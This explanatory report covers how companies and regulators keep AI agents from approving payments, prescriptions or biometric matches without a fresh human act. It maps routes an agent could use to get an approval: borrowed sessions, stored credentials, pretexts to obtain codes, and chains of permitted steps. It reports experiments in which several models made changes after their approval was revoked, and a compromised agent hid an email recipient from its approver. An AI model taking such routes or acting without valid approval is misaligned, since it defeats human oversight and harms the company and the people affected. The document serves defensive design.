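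The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This civil wrong requires that the speaker owed the listener a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the listener reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

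*Moffatt* illustrates how a tribunal may respond when a company blames its software, but it is weak authority for the claim that an AI agent can sign a contract. The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on bad information from the airline's chatbot. It did not find that the chatbot had offered Moffatt a discounted ticket or changed the terms of the one Moffatt bought. The airline cited its tariff in its defence but never supplied the relevant part, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether suitable terms would have protected it. The airline also did not explain what kind of chatbot it used.

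The airline chatbot case shows a limit of withholding approval rights, since the chatbot did not need permission to grant refunds in order to make the airline liable for one. Similarly, a purchasing agent that cannot release a payment may still tell a supplier that the manager has approved it. If the supplier ships the goods because of that message, the company may face a claim even though its payment controls worked. An agent that deals with outsiders therefore needs limits on what it may tell them about approvals. Ideally, the approval status would come directly from the payment system.

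### The prescription that only a practitioner can sign

American drug regulation is much stricter about letting an automated act count as a person's. The eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010) contains the federal rules for electronically prescribing controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because of the risk of abuse. An assistant may enter the prescription for a practitioner registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), but only the practitioner may sign it.

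The software has to display the patient's name, the drug and its strength, quantity and directions, the practitioner's details and certain other information. The practitioner then marks the prescription as ready to sign. While the information is still on the screen, the software warns that completing the next step is a legal signature and asks the practitioner to authenticate. If anyone alters the DEA-required information between the mark and the signature, the practitioner has to review the prescription again. Altering that information after the signature cancels the prescription.

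The practitioner must authenticate with two of three factors: something they know, such as a password; something they are, such as a fingerprint; and something they have, which must be a device separate from the computer. Because any two of these include a biometric or the separate device, an AI agent that had learned the password and taken over the computer would still lack a factor.

The protection is imperfect because the device may generate single-use codes, which an agent could ask the practitioner for under some pretext and then enter. The rules forbid practitioners to share their passwords or let any other person use the device, and practitioners who fail to secure these credentials can lose their registration. They must report a lost or compromised device within one business day of discovering the problem, and may be responsible for prescriptions written with it if they don't. These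 duties give practitioners a strong reason not to share the credential, even with a helpful assistant.

The eCFR rules also control who can grant permission to sign. In an individual practice, one designated person enters the permission and a second, who must be a DEA registrant, confirms it with two-factor authentication. In a hospital, two people approve the list of permitted signers, and two people in a separate department enter the permissions. An agent with administrator access therefore cannot make itself a signer on its own.

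A company could copy most of this design for its $48,000 payments, including the rule that two people must agree before anyone new can approve them, but it could not create the same legal consequences by itself. A controlled-substance prescription is invalid if the software does not meet the federal requirements, or if someone disabled a required function before the signature. Pharmacies also have rules about which electronic prescriptions they may process. A supplier has no comparable duty to check how the company approved an order unless their contract requires it.

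The rules date from 2010, and the provision on data entry refers to the practitioner's "agent" without specifying whether software can be one. The answer would affect who or what may prepare a prescription, but not who may sign it. Either way, a practitioner who approves information entered by an assistant is responsible if the prescription does not comply with the law.

None of this guarantees that the practitioner reads the screen. The rules do restrict bulk approval. One authentication can cover several prescriptions only if they are for the same patient and the practitioner has marked each one, so a practitioner prescribing for 60 patients must authenticate at least 60 times. That probably prevents some careless signing, although a tired practitioner can perform the same two steps 60 times without much thought. The software must also supply a monthly log of the prescriptions issued, which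 may reveal a forged one, but by then the patient may have taken the drug. A practitioner who discovers a prescription that he or she did not sign has one business day to report it.

### Two people to confirm a biometric match

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which it defines by their use. Under Article 14, providers must deliver these systems in a form that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This general duty does not reserve any particular act for a human, but Article 14(5) does so for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data, such as a camera system matching faces in a crowd against a database.

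The organisation using such a system may take no action or decision based on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, in the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces. They must be natural persons, which excludes companies and software, and must have the necessary competence, training and authority. This is clearer than NIST's dual-authorization control, under which a company could at least try to argue that an agent counts as the second approver. It is also hard to see how the second person has "separately" verified a match if they see only a notice that a colleague has confirmed it and click to agree.

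The rule need not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers two confirmations disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can have very serious consequences for the person identified. Governments may argue that border guards and police sometimes have too little time to find a second reviewer, the same concern that led NIST to warn about delays in emergencies. An exception for urgent cases would have addressed that concern more narrowly than one for whole fields of government work.

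The two-person rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, kept the wording of Article 14 but postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. These obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk because they belong to certain regulated products.

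Older systems may have longer to comply. If a private operator puts a biometric system into service before the December 2027 date, the high-risk obligations apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An organisation buying a biometric system in 2027 could therefore avoid the two-person rule for years, but it would be wise to ask for separate confirmation screens, since a later redesign could trigger the rule.

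### When a signature is too thin to count as a check

A person can approve something in law without having considered it. Under the uniform act, an electronic signature requires an intent to sign, and the commissioners would hold a website visitor to the conditions on a screen if the visitor could see them and clicked "I agree", without asking whether the visitor read them. By the same reasoning, if the finance manager approves 60 payments a day without looking, suppliers can generally rely on all 60 approvals. This is reasonable from the suppliers' point of view, because they cannot know how carefully the manager works. If careless approvals did not count, any commercial agreement could be open to doubt.

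Oversight rules have a different purpose. The two reviewers of a face match protect the person the camera picked out, and a careless confirmation gives that person very little protection. The requirement to verify the match as well as confirm it suggests that two quick clicks should not be enough. An approval could therefore bind a company to a security contractor even if the company has failed in its duty to the person the contractor removes from the building.

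Proving that a review was inadequate is harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise their own automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough. According to the paper, compliance tests are likely to be complex too. A regulator can easily check that two qualified people had accounts and used them. To judge the quality of their work, it would need to know how long they spent on each match, what images they saw, how often they rejected a match and whether the second reviewer already knew the first one's answer. It could also insert known false matches and count how many the reviewers caught. Long viewing times would not prove that the reviewers had thought about the images, but if a reviewer confirmed every planted false match,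 that would clearly show they were not checking.

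## How access-control theory tests whether an agent lacks the power to approve

A company that has removed its purchasing agent's permission to approve payments still has to check whether the agent can get a payment approved some other way. A list of the agent's permissions isn't enough to determine this, because it leaves out what the agent can get other programs and people to do. Access-control theory, which studies who can do what to which resources in a computer system, has dealt with this problem since the 1970s.

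### Permission and authority

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions determine what it may do to things it can access directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. Karp (2026) gave an example on a mailing list. If you may call a service, and the service updates a database in response, you have permission to call the service and authority to make the update.

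The standard illustration uses a file that lists the accounts on a Unix computer. Alice may write to the file and Bob may not, but Bob may send Alice messages. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks, then Bob has authority to write to the file. Miller explains in the thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) that this authority comes from Bob's permission to talk to Alice, Alice's permission to write, and Alice's willingness to do as Bob asks. A list of permissions shows the two permissions but not Alice's willingness.

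Removing a purchasing agent's approve tool removes a permission, but the agent may still be able to get its drafts approved. If a scheduled program approves every draft marked "routine", the agent can mark a draft "routine" and wait. If a finance manager approves everything the agent submits, the agent only has to submit the draft.

Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority. For approvals, the company should aim for least authority, because a fraudulent payment costs the same whether the agent approved it directly or through the scheduled program.

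How much access a program needs can depend on how it receives its instructions. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp` receives the names of two files, so it has to run with access to all the user's files in order to open whichever ones the user names. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`, which needs no other access. Similarly, an agent that receives an invoice number needs access to the whole invoice system to find the invoice, but an agent that receives a link to one draft needs only that link.

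Authority is harder to check than permission because it covers everything the agent could ever bring about, which depends on how every program involved will behave. Computing it exactly is intractable, so Miller recommends computing an overestimate. If the overestimate does not include the power to approve, the agent cannot obtain that power. If it does, the agent might be able to obtain it, but the test cannot confirm this.

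The crudest overestimate assumes that every program will do anything its connections allow. The purchasing agent can send drafts to the payment software, which can approve payments, so the agent might be able to approve payments through it. Under this assumption, the company could rule that out only by cutting the agent off from the payment software. A tighter overestimate accounts for how some programs behave. Suppose the payment software approves a draft only when it receives a signature made with a key on the manager's device, and nothing the agent can reach will make that signature. The agent then can't approve payments, provided the payment software works as described, so the company should test that software especially carefully.

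Miller defined permission and authority informally. In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of both, and of the bounds on each, using a small model of a programming language.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse authority that it holds for a good reason. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The story is "nearly true", with inessential details changed:

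1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The engineers wanted the compiler to record statistics in another file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information.
4. A user who had learned the name gave BILL as the file for debugging output.
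5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system saw the compiler's licence and allowed it.
6. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing information, which was lost.

The user had no permission to change BILL, and the compiler's job didn't require changing it. The compiler was a deputy for both the user and the engineers, with some authority from each, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using. It was supposed to write the debugging output on the user's authority, but the operating system accepted the licence that the engineers had given it for writing statistics.

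Hardy considered having the compiler check for the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and some users had good reasons to send output there. The engineers then let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

The purchasing agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the company lets it use the finance manager's session to report which payments are waiting. A clerk who isn't allowed to approve payments asks the agent to "clear" the $48,000 invoice. The agent takes this to mean approval and sends the request, which the payment software accepts because it comes from the manager's session. The payment the clerk chose is approved on the manager's authority, even though the manager lent the session only for reporting and nobody need have acted dishonestly.

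A supplier can make the same request as the clerk by writing it into an invoice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* classifies prompt injection as a kind of confused deputy problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. The survey recommends separately tracking who passed authority to whom and where each piece of information came from. For example, an agent needs authority to read a mailbox, and the messages in it may contain instructions from strangers. Before a tool acts, the system should check that the agent has authority for the action and that the content behind the request may trigger it.

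Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the engineers would give it another for the statistics file. A user without access to BILL could not give the compiler a capability for it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace the problem partly to "ambient authority", which a program exercises without selecting it. The purchasing agent's borrowed session gives it ambient authority, because every request the agent sends carries all of the manager's rights.

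Capabilities help less if the agent holds several and chooses among them by reading text. Miller and colleagues compare the choice to opening a door, where someone who tries every key on the ring until one works can still use a key for the wrong purpose. An agent that holds a capability to approve payments might use it because of instructions in an invoice, so the company should give it capabilities only for reading and editing drafts.

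### Two agents that approve for each other

Separation of duties is much older than computers. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, made it a foundation of their model of commercial security. In their example of a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Someone who controlled all four steps could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrived, but when different people control them, that fraud requires a conspiracy.

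A system can separate duties by role, so that people who prepare payments never approve any. It can also separate them by item, so that a clerk may prepare some payments and approve others, but may not do both for the same payment. A small office may prefer separation by item because two clerks can then cover for each other.

Two AI agents could also satisfy the rule for separation by item if one drafted the $48,000 payment, the other approved it, and they swapped roles for the next invoice. The log would record two accounts each time. But the fraud would no longer require a conspiracy, because one employee may direct both agents, or one forged document may mislead both, as with two agents used for dual authorization. A company that uses agents to meet NIST's AC-5 should therefore separate duties by role and reserve approval for people.

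### A test for the power to approve

Under a working test based on these ideas, an agent lacks the power to approve if no sequence of actions it can take produces a valid approval without an authorised human taking a new action.

The test covers sequences of actions because an agent may reach an approval through several steps that are each harmless. The approval must be valid, meaning that the payment system will accept it, so writing "approved" in a note doesn't count. The human act must be fresh, which rules out a login left open since the morning or last month's blanket consent to a supplier's invoices. Formal models of commit-time authorization address how to tie that act to one exact payment.

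Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman recommend a similar step in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) for testing whether an access right can spread. The tester should first remove from the model any trusted people who could grant the right themselves, since otherwise the answer is trivially yes. For the $48,000 payment, the company can imagine that every approver is away and unreachable. If the agent could still get the payment approved, it has the power to approve. The approvers' open sessions, saved passwords and standing instructions stay in the model because they keep working while the approvers are away.

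| Route to an approval | What the designer should ask | What the $48,000 payment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed sessions | Can the agent use a browser, computer or connection where an approver is logged in? | Approvers authenticate again for each payment, on devices the agent cannot control |
| Stored credentials | Can the agent read passwords, keys or confirmation codes in files, mailboxes or its own saved notes? | The approval key never leaves the approver's device |
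| Editable policy | Can the agent change approval limits, the list of approvers or its own settings? | Only people can change these, through accounts the agent cannot use |
| Other agents | Can any agent that reads this agent's messages or files approve payments? | No agent's account has the right to approve |
| Permitted actions that add up | Can a series of allowed steps trigger an automatic approval? | The agent cannot create all the records that an automatic approval relies on |

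The last route is easy to miss because each step looks harmless. Suppose the payment software automatically approves any invoice that matches an order and a delivery record. An agent that can place orders, record deliveries and enter invoices can get a payment approved by creating all three records. Nobody gave the agent a right to approve, and reviewing its permissions one at a time would probably reveal nothing wrong. Clark and Wilson's division of the purchase prevents this because warehouse staff would record the delivery. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as one of two principal gaps in current systems.

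A company with a dozen accounts can work through the table by hand, but one with thousands will want a program to do it.

### Why no program can answer the question for every system

Harrison and colleagues modelled a system's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

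A right leaks when a command puts it in a cell of the table that did not already contain it. The table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can make it leak. A leak is not always harmful, since people share files on purpose, so the authors remove trusted users before testing.

"Protection in Operating Systems" proved that no algorithm can decide, for every table and set of commands, whether the table is safe. The proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and "own" rights link the squares in order. Other rights record the symbol on each square, the machine's position and its current state. Each command reproduces one step of the machine, so a chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always detect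 leaks could therefore tell whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which was already known to be impossible.

No program can correctly determine, for every permission system, whether an agent could ever acquire the right to approve. A program can still give the right answer for many systems, or return "maybe" when it cannot tell. The authors compare this with programming-language grammars, for which no algorithm can detect ambiguity in every case, although people have proved that particular grammars are unambiguous. Miller complains that readers often take the 1976 result to mean that safety is never decidable, and points to at least three systems for which researchers have shown that it is.

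Harrison and colleagues identified two kinds of restricted system that an algorithm can check:

- In a "mono-operational" system, each command makes only one change. If such a system has a leak, a short sequence of commands will produce it. With *g* kinds of right, *s* subjects and *o* objects (counting the subjects), the original proof puts the limit at *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands before the leak. For four rights, five subjects and 20 objects, that is 505. The authors considered these systems unrealistic, since a single command cannot both create a file and make someone its owner.
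- In a system that cannot create subjects or objects, the table has a fixed size, so an algorithm can in principle examine every arrangement of rights. Ten subjects, 50 objects and four rights give 2,000 entries that can each be present or absent, or 2^2000 arrangements. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method for all cases.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later showed that the analysis of mono-operational systems had wrongly treated rights as if they could only accumulate, and they supplied a corrected proof. Other restrictions make checking much faster. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976 presented a system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

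A designer can avoid most of this difficulty by ensuring that no command available to any program can add the right to approve. An agent that can create sub-agents, open accounts for them and pass on its rights can produce an unlimited number of arrangements, but the right to approve cannot leak in any of them. The company can have people appoint approvers through a separate system, and let agents manage less sensitive rights more freely.

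This guarantee applies only to permission. An agent that never acquires the right to approve may still approve the payment through an open session or get another program to approve it.

### Permissions spread across several agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for indirect routes among an organisation's agents. The agents are points in a graph, with an arrow from one to another if the first might influence the second. An arrow requires either a resource that the first agent can write and the second can read, or a channel through which the two can communicate. Parisel assumes that a channel carries influence both ways, because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results that could contain an injected instruction.

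The contact must also be important enough. To measure this, Parisel arranges the organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at the top and departments and teams below. The distance between two resources is *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1), where *D* is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both, and *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. An arrow appears if the greatest distance between the relevant resources of the two agents reaches a threshold that the organisation sets.

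An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. This is deliberately a worst case, since influence over another agent is not control of it. The method then looks for three warning signs:

- An agent that controls another's access can also influence how that other agent behaves.
- An agent can influence whoever controls its access, which Parisel calls decision manipulation.
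- A chain of influence connects areas that the organisation wants to keep apart, such as finance and production systems.

In Parisel's worked example, a requesting agent writes a market-risk report and adds evidence to a review queue. A deciding agent reads the queue, controls a release that the requester wants, and can also read a deployment policy in engineering. The report and the policy are far apart in the tree, with a distance of 1.75 × 1/8, or 0.21875. This exactly meets the threshold, so an arrow runs from requester to decider. Each agent is well within the example's limit of 0.5 for an individual agent, so a review of one agent at a time would have passed both, but the method flags the pair for decision manipulation.

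The same settings would miss a similar problem with the $48,000 payment. Suppose the purchasing agent writes notes on invoices, and a second agent reads them and approves payments. If both work only within finance, which is at depth 2 in Parisel's tree, the distance between their resources is at most 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625. That is below the threshold, so no arrow appears and the method does not check for manipulation between them. If the notes are all the first agent can write and all the second can read, the distance is zero. Parisel leaves such local contacts to ordinary access controls. A company could lower the threshold, but it may then have to review many harmless pairs. For payments, it is simpler to flag any agent with the right to approve, however close the resources are.

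The model does not represent time, conditional approvals or delays in withdrawing access, so it treats an approval that expires in a minute the same as one that lasts a year. Parisel tested it on an invented organisation and left assessing its precision to future work. For now, the model is better suited to deciding which combinations of agents to examine than to certifying that a company's agents are safe.

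### When the agent shapes what the manager sees

An agent can pass the working test and still largely determine what the company pays, because it writes the summary, selects the attachments and chooses when to ask for approval. A manager who sees only this material may have little basis for refusing, so one can object that the agent makes the decision and the manager only carries out the last step.

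Miller's definition supports the objection. A manager who approves every draft is like Alice, who writes whatever Bob asks, so the agent has authority over payments even though it lacks permission to approve them. Parisel's second warning sign describes the same relationship between two agents. The graph contains only agents, so a company would have to add the manager to see the agent's influence over that person.

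The agent may still lack authority over some features of a payment. Suppose the manager compares each account number with a verified supplier record that the agent cannot edit, and refuses any payment that does not match. The agent then cannot send money to a new account through this manager, however persuasive its notes. But if the manager never checks whether the company needed the goods, the agent has authority to get unnecessary goods paid for. The company can examine the payee, amount, timing and purpose in this way, and give the manager independent information wherever the manager would otherwise rely on the agent alone. Interfaces that show the combined consequences of several payments may help the manager judge their purpose and timing.

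These conclusions depend on the manager's habits, which are less reliable than software. A manager who checks every account number on Monday may skip some on a busy Friday. If a comparison is simple enough for software, as it is with account numbers, the payment system should make it too.

The objection shows that passing the test is not enough, but the test is still useful. If an agent needs a person to act each time it makes a payment, it cannot release 500 payments overnight, and a manager who becomes suspicious can stop the next one. An agent that could approve payments itself could keep releasing them until somebody noticed.

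### What a proof of safety leaves out

Theory can prove that a model contains no path from the agent to an approval, but not that the model includes every path in the real system. Miller acknowledges that the thesis examines models rather than implementations and ignores covert and side channels, which pass information in ways that a system's rules do not classify as communication. Harrison and colleagues leave out what programs do with the data they read. Parisel's method needs accurate lists of resources, permitted actions and approval rights, but does not cover how to find or maintain them.

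Most omissions in a company's model will probably be more ordinary than covert channels. They might include an old account that nobody closed, or a spreadsheet of payments that someone uploads to the bank each week. To find them, the company can ask the bank for every way it accepts instructions, then list the people and programs that can use each one. A model based on the organisation chart would show only how payments are supposed to happen.

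The check also goes out of date. Parisel recommends repeating the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change. Connecting the agent to even one new tool could open a new path. For example, if the bank accepts payment instructions by email and the company gives its agent a mailbox, the agent might be able to pay the $48,000 by emailing the bank. A proof that covers only the payment software would still hold, but it would not cover this path.

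## Formal models and protocols that tie a human approval to one exact action

Suppose the finance manager approves the $48,000 payment at 10 a.m., and the payment system sends the day's transfers at 4 p.m. In those six hours, the agent might edit the draft, someone might change the supplier's bank details, or the manager might hear that the goods were faulty and withdraw the approval. At 4 p.m., the system therefore needs to check whether the approval still stands and whether it covers the payment order it is about to send.

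A time-of-check to time-of-use error occurs when a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old answer. An approval can also go wrong without any delay. If the screen shows a manager only part of an order, the manager's approval doesn't cover the rest.

### Commit-time authorization

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a rule that deals with both kinds of mistake. The system must have at least one complete, current justification for the exact effect at the commit, the last point at which it can still withhold that effect. For the payment, the commit is when the payment system hands the order to the bank.

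An effect *c* consists of an identifier, a target, an operation and a digest, which is a checksum of the full request. The official records at that moment are the state, and *x* stands for the state and the effect together. A justification *J* has five parts: a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and an eligibility claim *e*. Without the subscripts for the policy and the state, the formula for a valid justification is:

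Valid(*x*, *J*) = Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a justification that fails any of the eight conditions is invalid.

| Condition | What it requires | Example for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | The justification contains each kind of evidence that the policy demands, exactly once | The approval and the supplier record are both there |
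| Trusted | Each piece comes from an issuer that the policy trusts for that kind of evidence | The approval comes from the approval service and not from the agent |
| Coherent | Every piece names the same justification | The approval and the supplier record belong to one request |
| Live | The grant still stands and names the exact effect | The manager has not withdrawn the approval |
| Current | The facts behind the approval still hold | The supplier's bank details are the same as when the manager approved |
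| Ready | Any earlier steps are complete | The warehouse has recorded the delivery |
| Bound | The request about to run is the one that the justification covers | The payee, account and amount match |
| Eligible | The route that the request took is still open | Nobody has cancelled this payment run |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, but the premises, dependencies and eligibility claim are optional. The system may go ahead if at least one of the justifications offered is valid. For example, if either of two managers may approve a payment and both have done so, one can withdraw their approval without stopping the payment.

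The formula doesn't require a human. A policy engine can issue the grant, and so can a standing "always allow" rule, if the issuer derives a separate claim from the rule for each exact effect. A company that wants people to make its binding approvals has to specify that it accepts only those people's approvals as grants.

The system also has to check the justification and write the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise the manager could withdraw the approval between the check and the write, and the payment would still go out. A single database can do this easily if it holds both the approvals and the payments. If separate services hold them, the approval service can issue a reservation, which is a single-use permit for that exact payment. The payment system uses up the reservation as it writes the payment.

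In Santos-Grueiro's design, a reservation stays usable after the manager withdraws the approval. The payment can go out up to τ + 2ε after the service issues the reservation, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the maximum error of either service's clock. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to within a second, the limit is 12 seconds.

### A live approval for version 7 and a revoked one for version 8

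Without the coherence condition, a system can assemble an approval that nobody gave. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the change at that version. Someone later revokes approval 4, but nobody revokes approval 3.

| Evidence | Is the grant live? | Ticket version it names |
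|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7, which is out of date |
| Approval 4 | No | 8, which is current |
| Approval 3's grant with approval 4's version | Yes | 8, which is current |

A system that checked each condition separately would find a live grant, approval 3, and then a claim that names the current version, issued with approval 4. Both are genuine and up to date, so the system would make the change even though no live approval covers the ticket at version 8.

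Commit-time authorization refuses because a single justification must meet all the conditions, and these two claims refer to different ones. If approval 4 were still live, the system would reject the mixture but accept approval 4 with its own version. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed cases. It could plausibly arise wherever one service records approvals and another records versions, but there is no evidence yet that it has caused a loss.

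### How products and models handle approvals

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approvals that failed to match the action taken. They cover the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the personal agent OpenClaw, and the vendors have since fixed all the faults. In 12 cases, nothing had changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval did not cover. For example, Cursor left hidden arguments out of the command it showed users, and OpenClaw could carry out a file transfer on a different machine from the one approved. In the other five, something changed after the approval, but the product still treated the approval as valid. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even if someone had since rewritten it.

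Preventing the 12 mismatches would have required comparing each approval with the exact action, since checking only that the approval was still live would have missed them. The 17 advisories do not show how common either fault is, because Santos-Grueiro chose them to fit the problem and 13 of them concern OpenClaw.

Santos-Grueiro tested how agents respond when an approval changes by giving five models 18 tasks on test services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the service withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows the number of runs in which an agent finished the task by making an unauthorized change.

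| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface blocked some requests under its cybersecurity rules. Some failures in the "no signal" column were unavoidable because the agent had no way to discover that an approval had been withdrawn. In 14 of the 36 runs, however, it could have discovered the withdrawal by rereading the records. Four of the models still made unauthorized changes in 8 to 13 of those 14 runs, and Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

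Notices worked very well for GPT, Fable and Sonnet. The status tool helped much less, except with GPT, which was the only model to use it consistently. Neither is enough for a payment, because the manager can withdraw an approval after the agent last looks. When the service itself checked authority as it wrote each change, no unauthorized change went through. That result was built into the design, because the service and the study's scoring applied the same rule.

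Santos-Grueiro also tested the check on complete coding jobs, in which agents on the OpenHands platform fixed two historical bugs in a software library, tested the fixes and published them. He revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read it. When the release service checked only that the code repository had not changed, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. When it also checked the permission, they never published to production. In 11 of 12 runs they published instead to a staging area, which the release instructions named as a separately approved fallback, and in the other run the agent stopped. The fixes passed their tests in every run, so the code did not show which publications lacked permission.

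A benchmark that measures only task success would not detect that an agent acted without valid approval. Santos-Grueiro revoked the approval just before the agent's first change on three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Every model except Qwen still made the change in all three tasks, and the official scorer gave them full credit.

The check takes little time. CommitGate, the program that selects a justification in these experiments, added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median admission time compared with simpler code that enforced the same policy. The complete process, including the reservation, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

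False denials may be a bigger problem than the delay. In one test, batches of 16 programs tried to change the same record at once. Only one program in each batch succeeded, because its change altered the version that the other 15 approvals were tied to. A company should therefore tie an approval to the payment's draft and the supplier's record. If it used a version number for the whole ledger, every payment would invalidate the approvals still pending.

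### What the Lean proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the model. The proofs establish that every change in the model rests on one whole, valid justification, and that a reservation works once and for one exact effect. If the policy also requires a premise, every justification that the system accepts contains a live grant given at the current version. These results depend on several assumptions about the real system:

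- Every protected change goes through the checking system, which checks and writes in one step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters to the approval.
- The services that issue evidence are honest. They never reuse an identifier, and they record the version at which someone actually gave each approval.
- Nobody can forge a claim.
- For reservations, the clocks differ by no more than a known amount.

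Lean also checked counterexamples showing that the guarantee fails without certain assumptions. In one, a change bypasses the checking system. The proofs do not show that the Python services match the model, and they do not cover crash recovery or policy changes.

A payment could easily break the assumption about the policy. Suppose the draft names only the supplier, and the payment system looks up the bank account when it sends the money. Someone could then redirect the payment by editing the supplier record, without changing the draft's digest. To prevent this, either the policy has to list the bank details as a premise or the draft has to contain the account number.

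### What the approver must see and hold

Commit-time authorization assumes that the grant is genuine. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examine how a person gives a genuine grant. They argue that an approval protects an action only if someone who has compromised the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if it covers exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already apply the second condition to people by requiring that the code a payer enters be linked to the amount and payee on the screen.

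To test these conditions, Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU, which handles an approval as follows:

1. The agent sends its request to a gateway on a separate machine.
2. The gateway converts the request to a standard form, stores it and computes its digest. The agent gets back only a reference number.
3. The user opens the gateway's page on a phone. The page displays a card built from the stored request, and any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
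4. The user confirms with a passkey. The phone signs a message that contains the digest, the reference number and a random value that the gateway uses only once.
5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored request. If the agent sends different details at this stage, nothing runs.

The digest provides effect binding, and the card provides trusted rendering because trusted code builds what the approver sees from the action itself. Each approval expires and works only once. The phone signs with a private key that the agent cannot use, and anyone with the matching public key can later verify the signature.

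One attack that Kodathala and colleagues tested shows why binding needs a trustworthy display. A user asks an agent to email a report to a manager. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and omits only that copy from its description of the email. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the request when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card listing both recipients.

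Across all 23 attacks in that experiment, the models caught 30% when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the card. In most of those refusals, the models cited placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of real messages. Excluding those cases, the refusal rate would be about 2%. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether people would read the card carefully.

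Approval requests in existing software can fail to show which action the user is approving. Kodathala and colleagues tested the form version of elicitation, the Model Context Protocol feature for asking users questions. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both payments ran after the user accepted.

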